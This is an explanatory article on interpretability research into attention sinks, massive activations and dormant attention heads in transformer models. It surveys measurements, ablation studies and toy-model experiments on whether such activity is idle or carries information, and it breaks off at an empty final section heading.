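# Telling idle activity from computation when interpreting neural networks

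## Attention sinks, massive activations and the problem of idle activity

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Most such models are transformers, in which components called attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the positions available to it, and in many models most heads give the largest share to the first position. This happens almost regardless of what the text is about, even when the first position holds only a marker for the start of the input. Often, these models also contain a handful of internal numbers that are thousands of times larger than is typical and barely change from one text to the next.

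Attention sinks and massive activations complicate interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network computes. Researchers tend to start with whatever is large, frequent or consequential, but some of the largest activity in these models looks like it might be idle. Finding out whether it is requires some knowledge of how the model's parts fit together.

### How a transformer moves information

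A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Many models also place a beginning-of-sequence marker, the BOS token, ahead of the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made of an attention block (many heads working side by side) and a feed-forward block. Neither block overwrites the vector at a position. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that every position carries a running total, which interpreters call the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for block *i*, in the design that Llama and most similar models use, as

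$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{norm}(h_i))$$

where $h_i$ is the vector going in and $F_i$ is whatever the block computes. Because the stream is a sum, anything that one block adds stays there until a later block adds its opposite. The normalisation step, "norm", rescales the vector to a standard length before the block receives it. Blocks therefore respond to the direction of the vector and hardly at all to its overall size, and a single enormous entry squeezes the others towards zero.

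The feed-forward block works on each position separately, so only the attention heads carry information between positions. From the normalised vector at each token a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it compares that token's query with the key of every token *j* and obtains a score $s_{ij}$, which is high when the two vectors are large and point the same way. In models that generate text, *j* covers only token *i* itself and the tokens before it. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and the head's output $o_i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors $v_j$:

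$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The denominator is the total of all the numerators, so the weights from any one token sum to one. Suppose a head detects a pattern that the text does not contain, and it scores all eleven available tokens at 0. Each token gets a weight of 1/11, and the head still adds the average of the eleven value vectors to the residual stream. If the first token scores 4 and the other ten stay at 0, the first token gets $e^4/(e^4+10)$, or about 85% of the attention, and the head's output depends mostly on that token's value vector. If that vector is small, the head adds little to the residual stream.

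### Attention sinks

Engineers ran into the first-token pattern while trying to save memory. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, the work began as an internship project at Meta in the summer of 2023, on conversations longer than a model's training texts. A chatbot stores the keys and values of past tokens, and the obvious way to use less memory is to keep only the most recent ones. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the model failed as soon as the first few tokens were dropped. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the original four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60,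 so it hardly mattered what the tokens were. The term "sink" comes from graph theory, where it means a node that receives flow but sends none out.

Researchers had described the pattern before it got its current name. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces it to two descriptions from 2019. Vig and Belinkov called it "null attention", and Clark and colleagues reported a similar "no-op" in BERT, an earlier transformer that reads text in both directions at once.

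Xiao and colleagues also proposed that, because attention weights must sum to one, a head with no good match puts its surplus attention on the first token, which is convenient because every later token can attend to it. This explanation is plausible, but some later writers have built it into the definition of a sink. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 210 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a token as a sink only if it receives high attention and also contributes little meaning or use to the task. Their definition rules out sinks that pass on useful information, but whether such sinks exist should be settled by measurement. It is safer to define an attention sink by observation, as a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many other tokens, whatever the reason.

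In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) count sinks by averaging, for each head, the weight that all positions in a text give to the first token, then counting the heads whose average exceeds a threshold. They mostly use 0.3, and concede that there is no principled way to choose it. Barbero and colleagues applied the same measure to Llama 3.1 405B with a stricter threshold of 0.8. Over 170 prompts, 78.29% of the model's 16,128 heads gave more than 0.8 of their attention to the BOS token on average.

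A more striking figure, 98%, is also cited, but it is less reliable. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) states in its abstract that Llama and other popular models attend most to the first token in 98% of heads. The body of the paper claims only that this happens "up to 98%" of the time. In GPT2-Medium, one model it examines closely, the first token receives the most attention in 76% of head-token pairs. Su and colleagues repeat the stronger claim from the abstract.

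Measurements of sinks depend heavily on the definition. In Llama 3.1 8B, 45.97% of heads exceed the 0.8 threshold, while Gu and colleagues report that 99.02% exceed 0.3 in the closely related Llama 3 8B, on short texts of 64 tokens. A large share of attention on sinks also need not mean that heads focus on them all the time. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels and found that about 60% of attention went to sinks, under a broad definition that includes line breaks and the first 64 positions. Yet the median head put at least 90% of its attention there for only 3.8% of the tokens it processed.

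Sinks can survive drastic changes of input. When Gu and colleagues replaced natural text with random tokens, the share of sink heads in Llama 3 8B fell only from 99% to 91%. It dropped to zero when the input was a single repeated token, because all positions then have identical internal states and nothing distinguishes the first from the rest.

### Massive activations

The second oddity is a handful of very large values in the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined the stream of LLaMA2-7B on short sentences. Of roughly 40,000 values at a middle layer, at most four stood out, and the largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. These values were always in the same two dimensions, and they appeared only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Mixtral-8x7B they also appeared at some small words, such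 as "and" and "of", while in LLaMA2-13B they appeared only at the first token.

Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times the median or more. They describe the rule as loose, and like the definition of a sink above, it doesn't specify what the activation does. These values are odd more for their steadiness than for their size. Across 100 different texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, whereas ordinary activations had standard deviations larger than their averages. Massive activations also persist through most of the network's layers, because an early block adds them and a late one cancels them.

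Massive activations and attention sinks often occur at the same tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues argued that massive activations cause the sinks, but later experiments have separated the two. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed the massive activations in models they trained by changing the normalisation, and the sinks remained. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) lists further cases, including a published test where an added gate cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 while the first token still received 0.297 of the attention. Researchers therefore cannot infer one from a measurement of the other.

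### What interpreters do with activity

Interpreters have four main ways of deciding what a piece of activity is for. The most direct is ablation, in which they replace a component's output with zero, its average or its value on another input, then rerun the model to see what changes. If the answer gets much worse, the component presumably mattered.

An attribution score quantifies how much an input token or a component contributed to a particular output. Many methods compute it from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with the input. Some also compare the input with a blank or neutral one.

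Tracing a circuit is more ambitious. It means looking for a subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. A common test is to ablate everything outside the subset and check that the behaviour remains.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model trained to rebuild a network's activations from a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that a person can recognise what each feature stands for.

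All four involve a baseline, the reference state against which the interpreter measures activity or its effect, though interpreters often don't say which baseline they chose. A common choice is zero, which makes sense for a component that is normally near zero but is strange for a value that is normally 2,557.

### Three questions about one activity

When a researcher finds something large or frequent in one of these ways, three questions remain. Would the output change without it? Does it depend on the input? Is it specific to the task under study, or would the model need it for almost any text? Brain imagers have long argued over a related problem, since the brain is also active at rest. In both fields, it is tempting to treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the other two.

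The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B show why that fails. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four values to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity went to infinity on all three text collections, and average accuracy on five sets of test questions fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, about chance level. Zeroing the same number of medium-sized activations did no harm. When they instead set the four values to their averages over 100 texts, accuracy was 68.94% and perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47.

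These activations affect the model's behaviour, but they hardly depend on the input, since constants work just as well in their place. Nor are they specific to a task, since the same constants worked for encyclopaedia articles, web pages, books and quiz questions. If a researcher studying how the model answers yes-or-no questions only set these activations to zero, they would see the ability vanish and might well conclude that four nearly constant activations compute the answers.

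An attention head can show the opposite pattern, with almost no effect on most text but a large effect on particular inputs. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the BOS token by default and adds very little, because that token's value vector is small. When the preceding token is an apostrophe, the head switches sharply to it and adds a large update. Whether the head acts depends entirely on the input, so a test set without apostrophes would make it look permanently idle.

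## What it means for an attention head to do nothing

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B runs on every token, so saying that it does nothing most of the time is a claim about what it adds to the residual stream. Some researchers test such claims by checking whether the head's output is small, and others by checking whether the model answers just as well without the head. These tests can give different results, because a small output may change a close decision, and a large one may be redundant if other heads supply the same information.

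The term "no-op" comes from the processor instruction that leaves everything as it was, and strictly speaking it concerns size.

### Exact, approximate and conditional no-ops

A head performs an exact no-op at token *i* when its output $o_i$ is the zero vector, so adding it leaves the residual stream unchanged. Softmax almost rules this out because it gives every available token a weight above zero. The weighted sum of the value vectors can then be zero only if every value vector is zero or the weighted vectors cancel exactly.

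Real heads perform approximate no-ops, in which the norm of the output, $\lVert o_i \rVert$, stays below some small number $\delta$. Nobody has settled how small $\delta$ must be, and no single number would suit a whole model. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, a value vector norm of 1.0 may be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*). It makes more sense to compare a head's output norm with those of other heads in the same layer, or with the norm of the vector it is added to.

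A conditional no-op is an approximate no-op that a head performs for some tokens and not for others. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call this "adaptive" and separate it into a harmless place to put attention and a rule for when to put it there. Interpreters can't safely ignore a head that performs conditional no-ops, because it may be dormant on one text and active on the next. They could ignore a head whose output was near zero on every possible input.

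### Three routes to a near-zero output

A head's weighted sum of value vectors can be small in three ways. The head can attend almost entirely to one token whose value vector is near zero. It can divide its attention among several such tokens, for example the BOS token and a full stop. Or it can attend to tokens with sizeable value vectors that cancel each other. If two tokens have the value vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4), each of norm 5, equal weights give an output of zero.

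A researcher who looks only for heavy attention to the first position will miss two of these routes. One of them, cancellation, can't be detected from the sizes of the value vectors either. Cancellation is also sensitive to small changes in the attention weights. If the weights in the example change from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4, the norm of the output rises from 0 to 1. Because tokens differ from text to text, a head that relied on cancellation would have to rebalance its weights for each text, whereas a BOS token with a small value vector is available from every position.

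Heads can also cancel each other. A layer sums the contributions of all its heads before adding them to the residual stream, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that two heads' contributions may sum to zero. The pair is then a no-op even though neither head is one on its own, and removing one would let the other's contribution through in full.

### How small the sink's value vector must be

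When one token takes nearly all the attention, cancellation stops being a realistic option, and a short calculation shows why. The model multiplies a head's weighted sum by an output matrix before adding it to the residual stream, so let $v_j$ stand for the value vector of token *j* after that multiplication. Suppose that token *i* gives the sink *s* a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$, that the head's output has a norm of at most $\delta$, and that no value vector is longer than *V*. The output splits into the sink's part and everyone else's:

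$$o_i = \alpha_{is} v_s + \sum_{j \neq s} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The other tokens share at most $\varepsilon$ of the attention, so their part has a norm of at most $\varepsilon V$, whichever way their vectors point. The sink's part equals the output minus that remainder, and its norm can't exceed the two norms added together:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert v_s \rVert \;\le\; \alpha_{is}\lVert v_s \rVert \;\le\; \delta + \varepsilon V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

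Fesser and colleagues prove this bound. It means the remaining tokens have too little combined weight to cancel a large vector at the sink, so if the output is small, the sink's value vector must be small too.

Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its attention to the BOS token, and no other value vector has a norm above 5. If the BOS token's value vector has a norm of 0.1, the output's norm is at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.345. If the BOS token's value vector has a norm of 5, the output's norm is at least 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 4.5. The attention map is the same in both cases, but the second output is at least 13 times as large as the first. Some sinks have sizeable value vectors, so inferring from an attention map that a head is idle can be a mistake in practice.

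The bound weakens as the sink's share of attention falls. Even when the head's output is exactly zero, a sink that takes 0.8 of the attention may have a value vector a quarter as long as the longest one, and at 0.5 the bound no longer restricts the vector's length. A head that barely passes Gu and colleagues' usual threshold of 0.3 could output nothing with a large value vector at the sink, or could be active with one near zero.

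To see which route training takes, Fesser and colleagues trained a single head on sequences of 32 random vectors. For some tokens, the correct result was the token's own vector, so the head had to add nothing. For the rest, the correct result was zero, so the head had to subtract the token's vector. After training, the tokens that needed a no-op gave 99.29% of their attention to the first token, and the others gave it 1.22%. The first token's value vector had a norm of 0.063, compared with an average of 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

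They then changed the value vector while leaving the attention weights alone. Setting it to zero left the error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector raised the error to 0.500, so the attention could have carried a large update, and only the tiny value vector prevented it. When they instead redirected the attention to the other tokens, the error rose to 0.144. The set-up made this solution easy to find by providing a first token whose own result didn't count towards the error. Training evidently produces a near-zero value vector when such a token is available, but the experiment can't rule out cancellation in heads without one.

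### From BERT's separator token to vector norms

The no-op reading dates from research on BERT, whose inputs contain a separator token at the end of each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 pieces of Wikipedia text through the 144 heads of BERT-base. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separators. If heads spread their attention evenly, two separators among 128 tokens would get 1/64 of it.

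Clark and colleagues speculated that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply. In one eighth-layer head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the head picks out the right verb 86.8% of the time. Words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark's explanation seems better than the idea that the separator gathers a summary of the passage for other heads to read. If it did, the heads should attend widely over the passage when they update the separator, but more than 90% of the separator's attention went to itself and the other separator.

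"What Does BERT Look At?" tested whether attention to the separator token is a no-op by using gradients, which measure how fast BERT's prediction error changes as each attention weight changes. The separator starts to attract a lot of attention in layer 5, and from that layer onwards the gradients for that attention are very small. This fits a no-op, but a gradient describes only tiny changes around the current state. It also doesn't explain why such a large weight should matter so little.

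Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) gave the explanation in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. A token contributes its attention weight times its value vector to a head's output, but earlier analyses had used only the weight. The team measured the norm of the product, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} v_j \rVert$, on 992 Wikipedia sequences and found that the separator contributed little. The separator's weight and value norm had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

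They also found that common words have short value vectors in BERT. Rarer words tended to have longer ones (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights showed no such pattern. So a short value vector indicates an idle sink only when it coincides with a large attention weight.

Researchers have since found this combination in vision transformers, Llama and OLMo. Su and colleagues conclude from such studies that sink tokens consistently have much smaller value vectors than other tokens. But they don't count useful tokens as sinks, so their survey is a poor guide to how often sinks don't fit this pattern.

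### Heads that switch between dormant and active

BERT's direct-object head switches on and off from word to word, while some other heads switch with the type of text. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head active at a token if it contributes significantly to the residual stream there, and dormant if it contributes minimally. Their main example is a head in the middle of Llama 2 7B. On Wikipedia articles it attends to the first token, and on GitHub code it attends to a varied set of tokens. When they set its output to zero, the model's predictions got significantly worse on code and barely changed on Wikipedia. They chose this head because its behaviour is easy to describe. Many other heads also depend on context, some in ways that are harder to describe.

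To study how such heads arise, Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head on strings of characters. Most characters followed the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" or the space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. The feed-forward block learned the letter pairs, and the head learned to copy. On characters that weren't triggers, the head attended to the BOS token, which had the smallest value vector in the sequence. Removing the attention layer left the letter-pair predictions intact but made the copying worse than a random guess.

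The model had nearly learned both tasks after 1,000 training steps, but attention to the BOS token kept rising and the token's value vector kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this as mutual reinforcement. When a head has nothing useful to add, an ordinary value vector makes the prediction worse, so training shifts attention to whichever token does the least damage. Once that token receives most of the attention, its value vector causes most of the remaining damage, so training shrinks it, which makes the token an even better place for attention. They prove that in a simplified version of the model, if the sink's value vector is small and constant, the sink's attention score grows roughly as ½ log *t*, where *t* is training time.

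They looked for the same process in OLMo 7B, whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. In layer 24, the share of attention on the first token and the full stop quickly rose above 0.9, while the value vectors of these tokens shrank until they were much smaller than the other tokens' value vectors. The timing supports their account, though the evidence comes from one layer and one short prompt.

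*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve a task in which a head must act when a trigger appears and otherwise do nothing. A head that uses ReLU instead, which doesn't force the weights to sum to one, can solve the same task perfectly without a sink. At least for tasks like this, then, the sink is a consequence of softmax and would appear however the model was trained.

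Other parts of the model can help switch a head off. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) describes "attention deactivation neurons" in GPT-2's feed-forward blocks. When one of these neurons becomes more active, a particular head attends more to the BOS token and the head's output shrinks. The paper also describes neurons with the opposite effect.

This form of control is gradual. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

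$$o_i \approx (1-\alpha_{is}) \sum_{j \neq s} \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} v_j$$

where $\tilde{\alpha}_{ij}$ are the weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, derive this formula and read the factor $1-\alpha_{is}$ as a hidden gate. It works like a volume control. With 0.95 of the attention on the sink, the other tokens keep their relative shares, but the head adds only a twentieth of what it would add without the sink. At 0.5 it adds half. Calling a head dormant therefore means drawing a line somewhere on a continuous scale.

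The formula holds only where the sink's value vector is close to zero. Fu and colleagues checked this by setting the first token's value vector to zero and testing two models on nine benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Zeroing it only in heads that gave the first token more than 0.75 of their attention on average left Qwen3 8B's MMLU score at 75.46, against 75.42 for the intact model. Zeroing it in every head lowered the score to 50.27. Qwen3 14B's score fell less, from 79.05 to 74.67. They call the drop from zeroing it in every head negligible, which is plainly wrong for the smaller model. The first token's value vector seems dispensable in heads with a strong sink. In other heads, it either carries something the model needs or has a typical value that zero replaces poorly.

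### Counting inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran the broadest test of how common idle heads are. They scored every head in six ways across 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

| Score | Suggests inactivity when | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention weight on the first token | high | misses sinks at other positions; ignores value vectors |
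| Average entropy (spread) of the attention weights | low | also flags heads that focus sharply on a useful token |
| Norm of the first token's value vector | low | ignores whether the head attends to that token |
| Average norm of all value vectors | low | misses a head with one near-zero value vector among ordinary ones |
| Norm of the head's output at the last token | low | ignores all other positions |
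| Average norm of the head's output | low | can hide a burst of activity at a few tokens |

Dividing each score by its average over the heads in the same layer gave six more scores, for a total of 12. Different scores label different heads as idle. When each score labeled about 10% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B as idle, the heads with the most first-token attention made up less than 19% of those labeled by any score unrelated to first-token attention.

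A low score suggests that a head is idle but doesn't prove it, so the researchers next tested the effect of removing low-scoring heads. For each MMLU question, which came with five worked examples, they calculated the scores, set the output of every head below a threshold to zero, and recorded the model's answer. They varied the threshold to remove up to about 30% of heads, and also removed heads at random for comparison. The set of removed heads could change with each question.

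On average, they could remove 12.18% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. When they chose heads by attention to the first token, they could remove only 4.61%. The gap of about 7.5 percentage points is a share of all heads, so first-token attention missed around three fifths of the inactive heads that the other scores found. Their abstract understates this as a failure to identify "more than 7% of inactive heads".

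The average norm of a head's output, relative to its layer, was the best guide to which heads could be removed in 8 of the 14 models, and among the best three in 13. First-token attention did slightly better than all the alternatives in three models but did very badly in the OLMo 2 family. In one OLMo 2 model, first-token attention identified 2.14% of heads as removable, while the best alternative identified 20.60%.

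The method misses some heads partly because of where it checks for sinks. OLMo 2 often uses an additional sink later in the text, and Qwen2.5 7B tends to use the second token. A better search for sinks might find some of the missing heads from attention weights alone. But attention weights don't show whether a value vector is near zero or large, so measuring the head's output is safer.

The 12.18% figure is somewhat generous, because it uses whichever of the 11 other scores worked best for each model on the same questions. Measuring outputs before rather than after the output matrix seems to matter less. In a check on three models, the best score allowed 8.60% of heads to be removed when outputs were measured before the matrix, and 8.29% when they were measured after it.

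### What one benchmark can show about inactivity

The 12% figure is for MMLU. With the same procedure, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove 21.38% of heads on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and 14.45% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. They call their MMLU figure conservative because it is lower than these two, but a harder or more varied task might need more heads than MMLU does.

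All three are multiple-choice tests, in which the researchers read off the probabilities of the possible answers after a single pass through the model. These tests don't measure fluency, and small errors can't build up over hundreds of generated words. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues didn't test text generation, and they note that removing a single wrongly identified head there could ruin the rest of the output. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it can stay within 1% while the model loses some correct answers and gains others.

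The removed heads weren't necessarily silent, either. In one OLMo 2 model, selecting the quietest 15% of heads on MMLU required a threshold of 0.457, so some of those heads had outputs nearly half as large as their layer's average. The same model could lose 19.54% of its heads with little effect on accuracy. Many of these heads were inactive only in the sense that the model could answer without them, which is different from performing a no-op.

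The result also doesn't imply that a fixed 12% of heads are useless, since the experiment chose heads separately for each question. Fu and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that dormant heads "contribute minimally to any task", along with a later pruning study, *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), by Sok, Yeom and colleagues. Sok, Yeom and colleagues removed heads one at a time from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and found that removing those with the most attention on the BOS token consistently had little effect on MMLU. But Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so removing one may barely change the score even if that head was doing something. Guo and colleagues' code head would have looked just as expendable if it had been tested only on encyclopaedia articles.

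A researcher who calls an attention head inactive should specify the inputs, the token positions and the measure of activity. A head that is inactive on one benchmark may be active on other inputs. To show that it is inactive in general, a researcher would need to test inputs varied enough to include any that would activate it, and for most heads nobody knows which inputs those are.

### Why idling might be useful

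A sink seems to keep a head from doing harm when it has nothing to contribute. Barbero and colleagues argue that it also benefits the whole model by limiting how much information tokens exchange. Each attention layer averages over tokens, and repeated averaging makes their vectors more alike. In a transformer without residual connections or non-linear steps, the vectors at different positions approach their common average exponentially fast as the number of layers grows. Real models have both, so a complete collapse is unlikely, but Barbero and colleagues contend that deep models with long inputs still risk "over-mixing", in which the vectors lose the differences that matter.

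They measure mixing by sensitivity, meaning how much the final vector at token *j* changes when the initial vector at token *i* changes slightly. For a model with *L* layers they derive an upper limit:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{routes } i \to j} \bar{\alpha}^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

A route is a chain of tokens, one for each layer, along which a change could travel from *i* to *j*. Each $\bar{\alpha}$ is the sum of the weights that a layer's heads place on one link of the chain, plus a term for the residual connection, and *C* is an upper bound on how much any layer can amplify a change. Because the weights multiply, small reductions compound. If the weight on every link of a three-layer route drops from 0.5 to 0.05, that route's contribution falls by a factor of 1,000.

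The first token is a good place to put the attention that these routes lose. In a model that generates text, the first token can't attend to later tokens, so changes in those tokens never reach it and can't spread from it.

The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token also changes the weights. It also gives only a maximum, so a lower value reduces how much mixing is possible, but not necessarily how much occurs.

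Barbero and colleagues therefore tested this directly on Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, for instance "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread through the vectors at other tokens and later layers. The change stayed fairly contained when the prompt included the BOS token but spread much further without it, and removing the token also made the attention maps smoother.

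Their theory predicts this, but deleting the BOS token may do more than remove a sink. In small models they trained with this token always in first position, deleting it cut the share of sink heads from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its BOS token in a similar way, the test compares a working model with a broken one, and the damage could be causing the extra spread.

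Their training experiments, which avoid this problem, varied only the length of the texts across models of about 120 million parameters, each trained on 5 billion tokens. Sinks were almost absent with texts of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones, while the models reached similar losses. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with strong sinks rises with model size, from under half at 8 billion parameters to 73.49% at 70 billion and slightly more at 405 billion. Over-mixing would explain both trends, but the Llama models differ in depth, width and number of heads at once, and heads might more often have nothing to add in longer texts.

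Guo and colleagues' toy model is a stronger reason for doubt. It develops a sink even though it has only one layer, so mixing can't build up over depth. Sinks can therefore form without over-mixing. Over-mixing may still help explain why large models have so many sinks, since every head that avoids adding an irrelevant vector also reduces mixing.

Gemma's apostrophe head is consistent with both explanations. Barbero and colleagues compare it to an "if-else" statement, and the sizes of its value vectors support this comparison. In their example, the BOS token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest.

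## Attention sinks that pass on information

In Gemma's apostrophe head, the BOS token has a very small value vector, so attending to it adds little. If a sink's value vector is of ordinary size, the same attention pattern gives every token that attends to the sink a large, nearly identical update. Such a sink might gather information from the whole input and spread it, or supply a vector that later layers need.

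Fesser and colleagues describe two rival hypotheses about what a sink does. Either it lets the head perform a no-op, or it broadcasts information to other tokens. Under the broadcast hypothesis, the sink's value vector $v_s$ is not negligible, so each token *i* that attends mainly to the sink receives an update of about $\alpha_{is} v_s$. A strong sink can be idle only if its value vector is small, so the length of that vector largely distinguishes the two hypotheses.

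### A model trained to broadcast

To study broadcasting, Fesser and colleagues built a task that forces a model to share one token's content with all the others. A two-layer transformer received 32 random vectors and had to find the source, which was whichever vector pointed furthest along a fixed direction *u*. It then had to add a rotated copy of the source to every vector in the sequence:

$$y_i = x_i + R\,x_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j \langle x_j, u\rangle$$

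Here *R* is a fixed rotation. The source's position changes from sequence to sequence, so no fixed token can do the job.

After training, both layers gave the source more than 90% of their attention on average, so both appear to broadcast, judging by their attention maps. Fesser and colleagues then changed one layer at a time and measured the error in the final output.

| Change | Error if made in layer 1 | Error if made in layer 2 |
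|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Set the source's value vector to zero | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Use the source's value vector from another sequence | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Use an ordinary token's value vector from another sequence | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Redirect attention from the source to other tokens | 0.589 | 2.269 |

In layer 2, the sink carries the content the task requires. When the researchers swapped in the source from another sequence, the output's error against the right answer for that source fell from 1.914 to 0.230. An ordinary value vector changed the output by about as much, but left that error at 2.123.

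Setting the sink's value vector to zero does more damage in layer 1 than in layer 2, but replacing it with a value vector from another sequence works almost as well as keeping the original. The model evidently relies on something in this vector that the sink in nearly any sequence can supply.

Setting a value vector to zero also does more than remove the broadcast. The random vectors have entries with a variance of about 1, so a model that returned its input unchanged would have an error of only about 1. Errors of 3 and 4 are much larger than they would be if the answer were only missing the shared part. Later components never received a zero there during training and presumably handled it badly.

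### Measuring whether an update is shared

In a pretrained model nobody knows the right answer in advance, so Fesser and colleagues reused two measurements from the toy models. One is the norm of the sink's value vector divided by the average norm for the other tokens. A ratio near zero suggests a no-op. In the broadcast task the ratio was about 1.

The other is the rank of the head's update. The updates form a matrix with one row per token, and its rank is the number of independent directions needed to build all the rows. Suppose a sink has the value vector (2, 1), and three tokens give it weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If we ignore everything else they attend to, their updates are (1.8, 0.9), (1.6, 0.8) and (1, 0.5). These differ in length but all lie along one line, so the matrix has rank one.

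Real tokens also give a little attention to others, which adds many faint directions and makes the exact rank uninformative. Fesser and colleagues therefore use the stable rank, which gives faint directions little weight:

$$\mathrm{sr}(U) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strong the update matrix *U* is along each of its independent directions. The stable rank is 1.02 when the singular values are 10, 1 and 1, and 3 when all three are equal.

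A stable rank near one means that the tokens of a single input receive nearly the same vector, up to scale. It doesn't show whether that vector changes from one input to the next, which an interpreter needs to know before describing the update as information. It also doesn't mean that the tokens become alike. Adding an identical vector to every token preserves the differences between them, so a broadcast need not cause the over-mixing that Barbero and colleagues describe.

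### Two clusters of sinks in image models

Fesser and colleagues applied these measurements to vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Most vision transformers also have a CLS token, whose final vector represents the whole image. Unlike a text generator, a vision transformer lets every token attend to every other, so any token can collect information from the entire image.

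DINOv2 is a family of models that Meta trained on unlabelled images. In its larger versions, the CLS token is the main sink in the early layers, and patches are the main sinks in deeper layers. Whether a sink forms also depends on the head. In DINOv2 Large, some heads form one for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never do.

The sinks of DINOv2 giant, the largest version, fall into two clusters. In the early and middle layers, most have value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens, as the no-op hypothesis predicts. The cluster in deeper layers has value vectors of ordinary length and updates of roughly rank one, as the broadcast hypothesis predicts. Both clusters also appear in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions.

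Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer and counted sinks with a ratio of at most 0.2 as no-ops and those with a ratio of at least 0.5 as broadcasts. About a quarter of the model's sinks fell in neither group.

They then tested the clusters by altering sinks in pretrained models and recording how far the patch vectors in the final layer moved. For no-op-like sinks, it made little difference whether they set the value vector to zero, replaced it with the head's average sink value, or used the sink value from another image. Inserting an ordinary token's value vector or redirecting the attention moved the patch vectors much more.

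Fesser and colleagues found a strong effect when they zeroed the value vector of broadcast-like sinks or removed the attention to it, so these sinks contribute something that later layers use. Replacing the value vector with the head's average sink value, or with the sink value from a different image, did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector. They conclude that in the heads they tested, the shared update is largely the same for every image.

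### Updates that are constant but necessary

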